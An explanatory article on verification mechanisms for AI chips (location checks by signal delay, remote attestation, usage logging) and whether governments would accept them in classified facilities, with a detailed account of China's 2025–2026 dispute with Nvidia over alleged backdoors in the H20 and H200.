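# Would governments accept verification mechanisms on AI chips in military and classified facilities?

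## What the mechanisms reveal and what classified facilities forbid

AI chips are the processors on which companies and governments train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones. The United States restricts their export, and researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit how states use them. Both kinds of rule are hard to enforce because, once a seller has shipped a chip, officials have no dependable way to learn where it runs or what it computes. One proposed remedy is a hardware-enabled mechanism, which lets someone check or limit a chip's use through a function in the chip, in its firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls it) or in an attached device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists network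 cards and switches as other possible places for these functions, and includes some functions that would need only a software update.

Suppose a defence ministry runs five thousand AI chips in a guarded building, and someone outside wants proof that the chips are still there, or that nobody is using them to train a model above an agreed size. Military and intelligence agencies do buy computing that is housed this way. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reports that the cloud company CoreWeave and the contractor Leidos will run an AI cloud for American intelligence and defence users. Its data centres will be accredited as sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the secure premises where US agencies handle their most closely held intelligence.

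The ministry in this example is the host, the government or organisation in whose facility the equipment runs. The outsider is the verifier, who uses the evidence it receives to judge whether the host is keeping the rules. The supplier is the company that designs or sells the equipment, together with the state whose law that company must obey. Under American export controls, the verifier and the supplier are on the same side, so a foreign defence ministry may fear a backdoor (an undisclosed way for an outsider to read from or act on a device) or a kill switch (a way to disable the device remotely). O'Gara and colleagues expect that any scheme against misuse would have to cover government and military chips too, but they concede that secrecy matters most there and that spies already target computing hardware.

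### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location verification means checking that a chip is in its declared or permitted place, by signal delay, inspection or signed declaration. Satellite positioning is a poor tool for this. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that GPS signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre and that researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. The study favours timing messages to and from the chip instead.

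A landmark server, a computer at a known location, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs a reply with a private key that no other device holds, and the server measures the round-trip time. The signature stops the owner from having some other computer, closer to the server, reply in the chip's place. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and each one has to make the trip twice, so

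distance ≤ (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond.

A round trip of 4 milliseconds allows 2 milliseconds each way, which puts the chip within 400 kilometres of the server. The true distance is normally shorter, because routers add delay and cables rarely run straight. IAPS gives the example of a packet from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 kilometres to cover a distance of 7,500.

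A dishonest host can delay a reply or route it indirectly, which lengthens the round trip and widens the circle in which the chip could be. The host cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so added delay can only make the chip look farther away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls this "one-sided evidence". A fast reply to a server in Singapore places the chip near Singapore, but if the reply is slow, the chip could be in a forbidden country or a street away from the server.

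Radio and satellite signals travel faster than 200 kilometres per millisecond, at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, which is about 300. A verifier who wants a bound that no adversary can beat has to use the higher speed, which widens the 4-millisecond circle to 600 kilometres. IAPS tested this strict rule on real ping times and concluded that it might fail to confirm honest chips in more than half of cases. Working schemes therefore calibrate by having the landmark servers ping one another to measure how delay relates to distance on ordinary routes. The resulting circles are tighter than physics alone would justify, and a smuggler with a private fibre line can beat them because the replies come back faster than ordinary traffic would.

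Several servers produce several circles, and the chip lies where they overlap. An unsigned implementation plan that builds on the IAPS study and shares its title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites an accuracy of about 100 kilometres in Europe with 80 landmarks. That is enough to tell which country a chip is in, and a ministry may think it too vague to do harm. But the plan also requires owners to open their firewalls to the landmark servers. The first server passes the chip's network address to the others, and investigators may trace the route of the messages and consult the internet provider. Together, these steps could locate the chip much more precisely.

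*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates software-based delay checks as feasible in the near term. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), another IAPS report, developers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on its own version. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks on exported chips.

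### Proving what a chip runs

In remote attestation, a device produces a signed statement about its identity and the software it runs, which is then checked elsewhere. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) describes the general protocol. The fullest public account of Nvidia's version comes from outside the company. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how the H100 performs attestation, using intercepted messages between its parts.

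1. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number for one use only, so that nobody can replay an old statement recorded before someone tampered with the machine.
2. The chip reports measurements of its firmware and settings. Each measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the underlying code changes, and the H100's report has room for 64 of them.
3. The chip signs the report with an attestation key. It derives that key from a secret that Nvidia burned into the silicon at the factory, mixed with measurements of the firmware.
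4. The verifier checks the signature against a chain of five certificates that ends in Nvidia's own root certificate, and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of them.
5. The verifier fetches Nvidia's reference values for that version of the driver and firmware and compares them with the report. One mismatch, and the chip fails.

Nvidia is involved in nearly every step. It made the secret, signed the certificates, and publishes the values that count as correct. A customer can run the comparison on its own premises, but Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that even this local setup calls the company's cloud for reference values and certificate status. The certificate request itself reveals that somebody is checking a particular device, and the request for reference values reveals which driver that device runs.

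On Blackwell, the generation after the H100, the evidence can reveal more. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the remote party receives both a GPU report and a signed measurement of the virtual machine using the GPU.

Attestation helps the verifier more than the host. It can show that a chip runs the firmware Nvidia released, but not whether that firmware does anything the host would object to, which is hard to determine because most of the relevant code is closed. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers with the protective mode switched on and found 1,042 fields that still returned values. They could not tell what all of these fields were for, and asked Nvidia to explain. In arms-control terms, attestation is a tool for authentication, which satisfies the verifier that a device's readings are true, rather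 than for certification, which satisfies the host that the device leaks no secrets.

### Counting what a chip does

Usage logging records how much a chip computes, when, or on what kind of task. O'Gara and colleagues list what a meter inside the chip could count, including uses of the arithmetic units, bytes moved to and from memory, traffic between chips, energy, and clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. Co-author James Petrie has argued for counting clock cycles because they are easy to track, comparatively hard to falsify, and a fair proxy for the operations that go into training. The chip keeps the count in a protected area and signs the total with its private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the total came from that chip.

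If each of the ministry's five thousand chips performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, a month of continuous work comes to about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The ministry would need nearly eight months to reach that threshold. The monthly totals let a verifier police it, but they also show an intelligence officer when the ministry started a large project and roughly how large it is.

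More detailed records are possible. Training a big model leaves a recognisable pattern of many chips under steady heavy load with regular traffic between them, so a classifier can separate it from other work. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss proofs about the training data itself. Each refinement helps the verifier but reduces the host's secrecy. Some operating data may leave a site for ordinary commercial reasons, through telemetry, which means readings such as temperature, load and identity that equipment sends to an outside party. An engineer looking for a failing fan needs many of the same readings as an arms inspector.

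The record can also come from outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes using passive optical splitters to tap the cables that enter and leave a cluster, and recording hashes of the traffic. A separate facility, built to protect the host's privacy, would check compliance later. The design does not require a processor that both sides trust, which helps where neither side will accept the other's electronics.

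### What an adversary would learn

The comparison below assumes the worst case for the host, in which an adversary reads everything the verifier receives and can see where the messages come from.

| | Ping-based location | Remote attestation | Usage logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the site | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Position | Within tens to hundreds of kilometres; the network address may narrow it | Only through the network address | Only through the network address, if the log travels online |
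| Size | Number of chips that reply | Number of distinct device keys | Number of chips reporting, and total computation |
| Activity | Whether chips are switched on | Little beyond the times of checks | How much, when, and perhaps what kind of work |
| Software | No | Firmware and driver versions, security settings | Not directly |
| Connection needed | Live and two-way, to several outside servers | An exchange with the verifier, plus the supplier's reference data | None while recording; totals can leave in batches |

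People worry first about revealing a chip's location, but for many ministries this may be the least damaging disclosure, since a building that draws megawatts of power is hard to hide from satellites. The chips' activity is harder to observe from orbit. Reporting the exact firmware version creates another risk, because an attacker who knows it can look up its known flaws. A facility that opts out could still attract attention, since IAPS suggests that regulators treat chips that never report, or that stop reporting, as suspicious.

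### What classified facilities forbid

The American rules are the easiest to examine because they are public. *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (ICD 705), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires every SCIF in the intelligence community to meet uniform standards. The US government has been applying these standards more strictly. A January 2025 memorandum gave all SCIFs in the United States, and the similar rooms that house special access programmes, until the end of 2028 to comply, according to the trade association SIA (2026).

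A separate catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute, covers outgoing connections. Control SC-7(26), reproduced with its guidance in myctrl.tools' *SC-7(26) Classified National Security System Connections*, prohibits connecting a classified national security system directly to an external network without a boundary protection device. Typical approved devices are managed interfaces and cross-domain systems, which control what may pass between networks of different classification. The rule therefore permits supervised connections, but many secure sites are stricter and keep an air gap, which physically separates a network from the internet and from all less trusted networks.

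Radio signals are a second worry. All electronic equipment gives off stray signals, and an eavesdropper can sometimes reconstruct data from them. *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*, an article from the Society of American Military Engineers, traces the discovery to Bell Labs engineers in the Second World War, who found that their encryption machines were leaking message patterns. Countermeasures against such leaks, codenamed TEMPEST, are among the most complex parts of a SCIF's design. People who run these facilities are therefore unlikely to welcome a verification mechanism that transmits by radio.

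Yet one of the newest location schemes calls for a transmitter. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) puts a 5G radio inside the GPU package so that the timed reply never passes through the host's software. In simulation, the system rejected every reply that an attacker relayed over fibre from 300 kilometres away, whereas with default 5G settings it could reliably catch relays only from 2,000 kilometres away. This improves export enforcement in commercial data centres, but in a SCIF it would put a mobile phone's radio in every GPU.

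The SAME article describes a regime in which country-of-origin rules apply and builders lock up every item to be installed, "from bags of screws to entire air handlers", once it has been inspected or pre-approved. Firmware is hard to check this way because Nvidia's mostly arrives as signed binary files that outsiders cannot read, and because it keeps changing. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia usually bundles firmware for one of the GPU's control processors with its driver releases, so each driver update can bring in code that nobody on the host's side has vetted.

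Outside maintenance runs into the same barriers. A supplier's engineer who logs in remotely needs a connection that the facility blocks, and one who comes in person brings tools and parts that need inspection. Verification could make the host more dependent on such visits. O'Gara and colleagues consider sealed enclosures that would stop the owner's staff from tampering with chips, but acknowledge that the seals would also stop the staff from making repairs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites a fleet of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate the ministry would have to break a seal some twenty times a year, each time with the verifier's consent or presence.

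### What can cross an air gap

Ping-based location verification does not work across an air gap, because it relies on timing a live signal's round trip between the chip and a server. Carrying the messages on a disk would be far too slow. A one-hour round trip would show only that the chip was within 360 million kilometres of the server, more than twice the distance to the Sun. O'Gara and colleagues list compatibility with air gaps among the open problems of location checks. A verifier could install a sealed landmark server inside the facility and collect its results later, but would then need an inspection to confirm where that server was.

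*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* discusses alternatives that don't require connecting the chip to anything: visits by auditors, fixed cameras, live video tours that an auditor directs, and random recall, in which American officials name a serial number and the owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a US embassy or trade office. But these methods bring strangers or cameras into the building, or send out a processor that has handled secrets, and the operators of a classified facility may find that no more acceptable than a network connection.

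Attestation can still work across the air gap because no step depends on speed. An officer can carry the nonce in on a disk and the signed report out. Nvidia already sells something close to the missing piece. Its *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, an on-site system that stores copies of the reference values and certificate status for air-gapped customers who sign an agreement with the company. But attestation is weaker in this form because the verifier's information is less current. The nonce proves only that the chip made its report after the verifier issued the number. With a weekly courier, the verifier gets one snapshot a week, and the host could run different software on the other six days.

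Usage logs are the easiest data to get out of a classified facility. A meter can count for months without a network connection, and the host can export the signed totals on a schedule, through a cross-domain system or on a disk, after its security officers have read every line. That inspection is only effective if the file is short, in a fixed format and readable by the host. Even then, a determined designer could hide data in details that look innocent. To counter this risk, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* specifies a gateway device that would remove timing signals and messages hidden in network headers.

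Traffic in the other direction is easier still. O'Gara and colleagues describe offline licensing, in which a chip performs a set amount of work and then slows down or stops until its owner loads a new licence, signed with the licence provider's private key. Nothing has to leave the building, so an air gap, though the strongest defence against a mechanism that reports on a chip, doesn't protect against one that disables it. An air gap could even cause a chip to be disabled. The implementation plan for location checks suggests that chips might throttle or deactivate themselves after failed verification attempts, and a chip that can't reach a landmark server will fail every attempt.

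### Four questions for every case

Governments have faced versions of this choice before, with fighter aircraft, nuclear warheads and their own office computers. The technology differs each time, but four questions make the cases comparable.

1. Who designed the mechanism? A host can examine equipment it built or helped to build. With a supplier's closed firmware it has only the supplier's word, unless the parties design the doubt away. One method is an information barrier, equipment that measures something secret but shows the verifier only an agreed answer, such as yes or no.

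2. Who holds the keys? Location checks and attestation depend on a private key that the chip's owner cannot read, since an owner who could copy it could load it into another chip somewhere else and have that one reply. The verifier's confidence thus requires the host to run a device with a secret inside it that the host may not see. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* tries to do without the maker's keys by recognising each chip from a physical fingerprint, but it offers weaker guarantees and suits hosts who cooperate.

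3. What leaves the site? The possible answers run from a continuous stream of telemetry to one yes or no a year. It also matters whether the host can read the data before they go, and whether they reach the verifier alone or pass through the supplier's servers on the way.

4. Can the mechanism act as well as report? A leak costs the host a secret. A kill switch could cost it the use of its computers in the middle of a war, at a moment of the supplier's choosing, and a licence that simply runs out would have the same effect without anyone having to send a signal.

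## China's questioning of Nvidia over the H20 chip

In the summer of 2025, China publicly asked Nvidia several of these questions about the H20, a chip the company designed for Chinese customers to comply with American export limits. The H20 has less computing power than Nvidia's best chips, but its fast memory makes it well suited to inference, which means running trained models. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. About two weeks later, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia over fears that outsiders could track H20 chips and turn them off remotely (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*).

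### What the regulator alleged

The CAC's 31 July statement relied on two American sources. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator said that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry "tracking and positioning" functions, and that American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. The CAC named neither the lawmakers' bill nor the experts. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible 'Security Risks' of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) describes the remark about lawmakers as an apparent reference to the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks.

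The CAC wanted Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 chips it sold in China and to submit supporting materials, but did not specify which materials would suffice. It acted under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), a commentary that translates the CAC's statement, identifies the relevant articles as 56, 44 and 64 respectively. Each lets officials summon a company's representatives after discovering significant risks in a network or in the handling of data. The articles address firms that run networks or process information, so they fit a chip seller rather loosely.

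A summons under these laws is not normally a penalty, and the fines that could follow are capped at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for a company. That August, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that China could be a $50 billion market for the company that year, according to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025). A formal cybersecurity review was a far greater threat to Nvidia because it can bar a company from selling to whole classes of customers.

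On 21 July the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, had already warned on WeChat that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips, devices or software and use them to collect data or switch on microphones. According to Geopolitechs, the ministry suggested that people in key confidential posts use Chinese-made chips and operating systems. It also recommended routine precautions such as checking device logs and watching for abnormal traffic. Two days later the White House published an AI Action Plan that told US agencies to explore "new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips, wording that could reasonably lead a Chinese official to ask which features already existed.

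### No published finding

The CAC published no technical finding with the summons and identified no faulty component, firmware version, test or suspicious message from an H20. Later Reuters and Bloomberg reports describe official suspicions but no test result. In the weeks around the summons, Chinese authorities also wrote to companies asking, among other things, whether they had found security problems in Nvidia's hardware, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025). This suggests that the authorities did not already have proof, though they may have wanted corroboration.

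Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, was sceptical of a deliberate backdoor because the announcement contained so little detail. A reader quoted his remark in reply to *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), a post about the accusation on Schneier's security blog.

Parts of the allegation were nevertheless true or plausible. American interest in tracking chips was public, since Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) had described the plan in early May. A rudimentary location check for the H100, the H20's more powerful relative, suggests that the technology was also fairly close to use. None of this shows that Nvidia had built tracking into the H20, let alone that anyone could operate it without the owner's help. The claim about remote shutdown had weaker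 support. Researchers had proposed chips that stop working without a fresh licence, but the CAC offered no evidence that Nvidia sold any.

An outsider also could not easily have shown that the H20 had no backdoor. Most of the relevant firmware is closed, so a Chinese laboratory might find the same kind of unexplained register fields that Gu and colleagues found in the H100. Such fields give a ministry a reason to withhold certification, but they are not evidence of a backdoor.

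### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia denied the allegation on the day of the summons, saying that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. It published a longer reply within a week. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the reply's author as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* notes that Nvidia published it in both English and Chinese. Reber was answering both Beijing, which suspected that the chips had control functions, and some people in Washington who wanted to require them.

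In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber argues that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure. Anyone who learns to operate it, including a criminal or a hostile state, gains power over every chip that has it, and Nvidia's chips also run in medical scanners and air-traffic systems. Good security needs several layers of protection, so that no single flaw brings down the whole system. Reber adds that the law has wisely required companies to fix vulnerabilities rather than create them, and recalls how quickly governments and industry responded to Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws that researchers found in ordinary processors.

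Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Clipper encrypted users' communications but gave the government access through key escrow, in which the authorities can obtain copies of the keys. Researchers found flaws that would have let people tamper with the system, and Reber says the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence.

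Clipper is a good comparison for a kill switch or a hidden channel into a chip's memory. It fits location checks less well, because a server that times a signed reply gets no access to the data on the chip. A mechanism required by Congress would also be public, while much of Reber's argument is against secret ones. A disclosed mechanism can still be dangerous, and a ministry could object to a public kill switch as strongly as to a secret one.

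Advocates of chip controls sometimes cite the functions that let people find or wipe a lost smartphone. Reber answers that these are optional software under the user's control. He defends Nvidia's own diagnostic and monitoring tools because customers use them knowingly and with consent. He objects to controls that the owner cannot remove, which he compares to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. By this reasoning, Nvidia could still offer location software that customers install themselves.

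For a Chinese ministry, the denial had two weaknesses. It came from the supplier, and the ministry could not check it independently. It also described the chips as they were in August 2025, but Nvidia is subject to American law, and the bill before Congress would require location checks on the chips it exports.

### Trackers in the boxes

On 13 August, two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips. Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025), which carries the report, cites two people with direct knowledge who said the authorities tracked only selected shipments under investigation that officials considered at high risk of illegal diversion to China. Five other people, who work in the server trade, knew of trackers in shipments from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro, whose machines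 contain Nvidia and AMD chips. Reuters could not establish how often the authorities had used trackers or when they began.

The trackers were usually in the packaging, but one 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones hidden in the packaging, and some inside the servers. Dell said it did not know of a government programme to put trackers in its products. Nvidia declined to comment to Reuters but told another outlet that it does not install secret tracking devices, a statement quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*.

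US officials have put trackers in shipments since at least 1985, when customs officers with a search warrant intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put one inside. One of Reuters' sources said that export agents sometimes get a judge's warrant to place a tracker and sometimes only administrative approval, and that a company not under investigation may or may not be told.

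A tracker of this kind is a separate device added after manufacture. It shows where a crate or server is, but it is not involved in the chip's computing, so it cannot report what software is running or stop it. A buyer can also find and remove it. Two China-based resellers told Reuters that they routinely inspected servers for trackers, and US prosecutors quoted a message in which one alleged smuggler told another to "look for it carefully". A function built into the chip or its firmware would be present in every unit of that model. The buyer could not physically remove it, and it might record or limit the chip's work.

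The disclosure therefore did not support the CAC's claim about the H20, which Nvidia was selling to China legally. But the authorities had opened shipments in transit and hidden electronics inside the servers, perhaps in some cases without the manufacturer's knowledge. A security officer who fully accepted Nvidia's denial would still have reason to take apart every server on arrival.

### Guidance to companies, and the Micron precedent

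China first restricted the H20 through letters to firms. Bloomberg reported on 12 August that the authorities had spent several weeks discouraging a range of firms from using the chip, most strongly for government or national security work by state enterprises or private companies. The guidance was not an outright ban, and Bloomberg compared it with Beijing's earlier limits on Tesla cars and iPhones at certain institutions and sites. Officials also asked the firms why they bought the H20 instead of a Chinese chip and whether they needed to.

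Some companies may have received firmer instructions. According to Asia Times, The Information, a technology publication, reported that the CAC told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend their H20 orders while it investigated security risks. Nvidia replied that the H20 was "not a military product or for government infrastructure" and that China had never relied on American chips for government operations, just as the US government would not rely on Chinese ones. Nvidia was in effect giving up the most sensitive customers to keep the commercial ones.

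The CAC could have used a stronger measure, a formal cybersecurity review, as it had already done with Micron, an American maker of memory chips. It opened a review of Micron's products on 31 March 2023 and ruled on 21 May that they had failed. The ruling barred operators of critical information infrastructure, mainly government agencies and state-owned enterprises, from buying them. According to Geopolitechs, some of these operators removed Micron chips from their supply chains, and companies not covered by the ban also became wary. Micron lost enough business because of the ruling that Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, and Senator Chuck Schumer raised the matter directly with the Chinese government.

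Nvidia's case began with a summons and informal letters, and as of the Geopolitechs commentary Chinese officials had not used the words "cybersecurity review". Informal guidance is easier to reverse and leaves less for a company or a foreign government to contest. The Nvidia and Micron cases also had different grounds. Geopolitechs considers the CAC's reliance on American location-verification plans the new element in the H20 case. Micron lost its sensitive customers two years before the Chip Security Act existed, so a promise from Washington to drop location checks would not necessarily bring American chips back into Chinese government buildings.

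### State-funded data centres

By November 2025 the restrictions reached beyond security work. Officials had told new data centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide on projects further along case by case.

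Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, who did not say which body had issued the guidance and did not know whether it applied nationwide. The guidance could affect many projects, because most Chinese data centres have received some state money, and AI data centre projects had received over $100 billion of it since 2021. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the guidance as in force with no revocation date. Nvidia said its share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 per cent in 2022 to zero by then.

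This rule applies to data centres according to who funded them, so it covers a state-funded centre that predicts crop yields but may not cover a privately funded one with more sensitive data. That is a strange way to guard against espionage, though it suits a government that wants to direct its own spending.

### The H200 in 2026

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Beijing's response changed several times within a month. On 8 January 2026, The Decoder (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that China would soon approve imports for commercial use but still bar the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises because of security concerns.

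Days later, customs officials told their agents that the H200 could not enter the country. Tech Newsday's *Chinese customs blocks Nvidia’s H200 imports, sources say* (2026) quotes one person briefed on the instruction as calling it "basically a ban for now". Officials also called in technology companies and told them not to buy the chip unless absolutely necessary, according to MyInd's *China blocks Nvidia’s H200 AI chips at customs* (2026). On 28 January, TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026) reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them.

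Nvidia's H200 sales to China were delayed. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* (2026) attributes part of the delay to an American security review and to customers who would not order until they knew the licence terms. In late February, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had still sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

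By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. TrendForce, summarising Reuters, says that the firms pulled back after guidance from Beijing, where officials feared that large imports would hurt Chinese chipmakers. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* adds a worry that someone might introduce hidden vulnerabilities as the chips passed through US territory on their way to China. The disclosure about trackers made that worry hard to dismiss. But because both governments were obstructing the sale, the lack of deliveries cannot be attributed to Chinese suspicion alone.

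### Responses to American tracking and access rules

Chinese critics have objected to location checks on grounds of sovereignty as well as espionage. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) examines a draft US export rule that the administration withdrew in March 2026. The paper warns that if Washington made location verification a condition of buying chips, even research institutions in Europe or Asia could come within the "traceable reach" of American regulators. It also argues that inspections by US officials would turn a data centre in another country into something like an American enclave. This objection would apply even to a perfectly secure mechanism, because it concerns who has the authority to check.

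China's official protests in November 2026 were about access to chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced new limits on China's remote use of advanced chips. *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump was only days away. The ministry complained that Washington was abusing export controls and disrupting trade, but did not mention backdoors.

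On 30 November, Nvidia began requiring some cloud companies outside the United States to run software that checks where their chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The CAC's fear of tracking thus became partly true for some of Nvidia's customers, through software they knew about.

### What military and military-linked buyers sought

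Public procurement records suggest that China's armed forces have continued to seek Nvidia's chips, which one might not expect if Chinese institutions believed the chips were unsafe. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, draws on thousands of AI-related documents that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published over about three years. It reports hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to support electromagnetic and infrared modelling. In July 2025, the month of the summons, another request specified a server with H20s for a simulation system.

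*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, provides further evidence from universities. It covers six and a half months of contracts and finds at least 56 restricted chips, worth 11.9 million yuan. An institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology bought four A100s, an older Nvidia chip.

*PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of 26 procurement and corporate records. In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, which conducts research on military aircraft and missiles, bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan. It had also signed five contracts that year to rent computing power, two of which gave its cybersecurity school access to servers with eight H200s each. Beihang University, which also has close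 defence ties, bought four A800s, a version of the A100 made for China that Washington later also restricted.

| | Period | Records | Main count | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McFaul and Bresnick | 2023 to 2026 | Thousands of PLA procurement documents | Hundreds of requests for US-designed AI hardware | Military units and laboratories |
| C4ADS | 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 | Procurement contracts | At least 56 restricted chips | Universities and research institutes, several with only indirect military ties |
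| Baptista | 2026 | 26 procurement and corporate records | Two H200s and five rental contracts at one university, plus purchases elsewhere | Universities and public institutions, several close to the defence industry |

The figures cannot be added together, since the datasets may overlap and one counts requests while the other counts chips. A request also does not show that chips were delivered. EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026) notes that the record of the H200 purchase does not confirm that the cards were delivered or where they came from, although Baptista notes that Chinese law requires public buyers to verify that a supplier can fulfil the order. The two cards were for the university's management school, so the purchase is not proof of a weapons programme. Asked about reports of the purchase, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that she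 was not aware of the specific situation and objected to American blacklists, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

The records also do not show how buyers use the hardware. A PLA laboratory may take its H100 servers apart to look for anything hidden, then keep them behind an air gap, where a ping-based tracker would be useless. Secret facilities probably do not advertise their purchases at all. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot estimate the scale of the PLA's use. Many of their documents require domestic technology. The quantities that can be counted are small. The three companies that Beijing cleared in January 2026 had permission to buy about seven thousand times as many chips as C4ADS found.

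Even so, some Chinese military units asked for these chips by name in public documents. Those requests contradict the strong version of Nvidia's argument, that the Chinese military has no interest in American chips because it could never trust them.

### Three readings of Beijing's conduct

If China's security concern was sincere, it would impose its strictest limits on sensitive users and keep them when it relaxed the rules for everyone else. China imposed such limits in August 2025, and the Bloomberg report of January 2026 describes it keeping them while relaxing the rules for others. The lack of a technical finding only slightly weakens this reading, because a cautious ministry could refuse equipment from a rival country's supplier without proving that it contains a backdoor. The PLA's requests fit this reading less well. Local units may have valued performance over central advice or trusted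 their own isolation measures, but the requests suggest that the belief that the chips were too dangerous to use was not shared throughout the Chinese state.

If the suspicion was mainly a bargaining tool, China's pressure should have risen before negotiations and eased after American concessions. China did summon Nvidia during trade talks, and US officials had linked H20 sales to supplies of Chinese rare earths. But China denied that it had asked for the H20, and it complained after Washington had already allowed the sales. It then tightened the rules on data centres during a pause in trade hostilities. Refusing the chip could still have given China leverage, because the Trump administration wanted the sales and had negotiated a 15 per cent share of the revenue. Bargaining may explain the timing of some announcements, but it is a poor explanation for the direction of policy.

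Support for domestic chips explains more of the record. If that was Beijing's aim, it would be expected to limit purchases by ordinary commercial buyers, including from other American suppliers, with exceptions where Chinese manufacturers cannot meet demand. Officials were urging companies to choose Chinese chips as early as September 2024, months before the location bill. Bloomberg's sources said that the 2025 campaign affected AMD as well as Nvidia. In January 2026 Beijing was considering a quota that would have required Nvidia's customers to buy domestic chips too, and it later approved a very large order for three companies with urgent needs. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, described the strategy in August 2025 as creating a captive market big enough to absorb Huawei's supply while letting companies buy H20s to meet the remaining demand.

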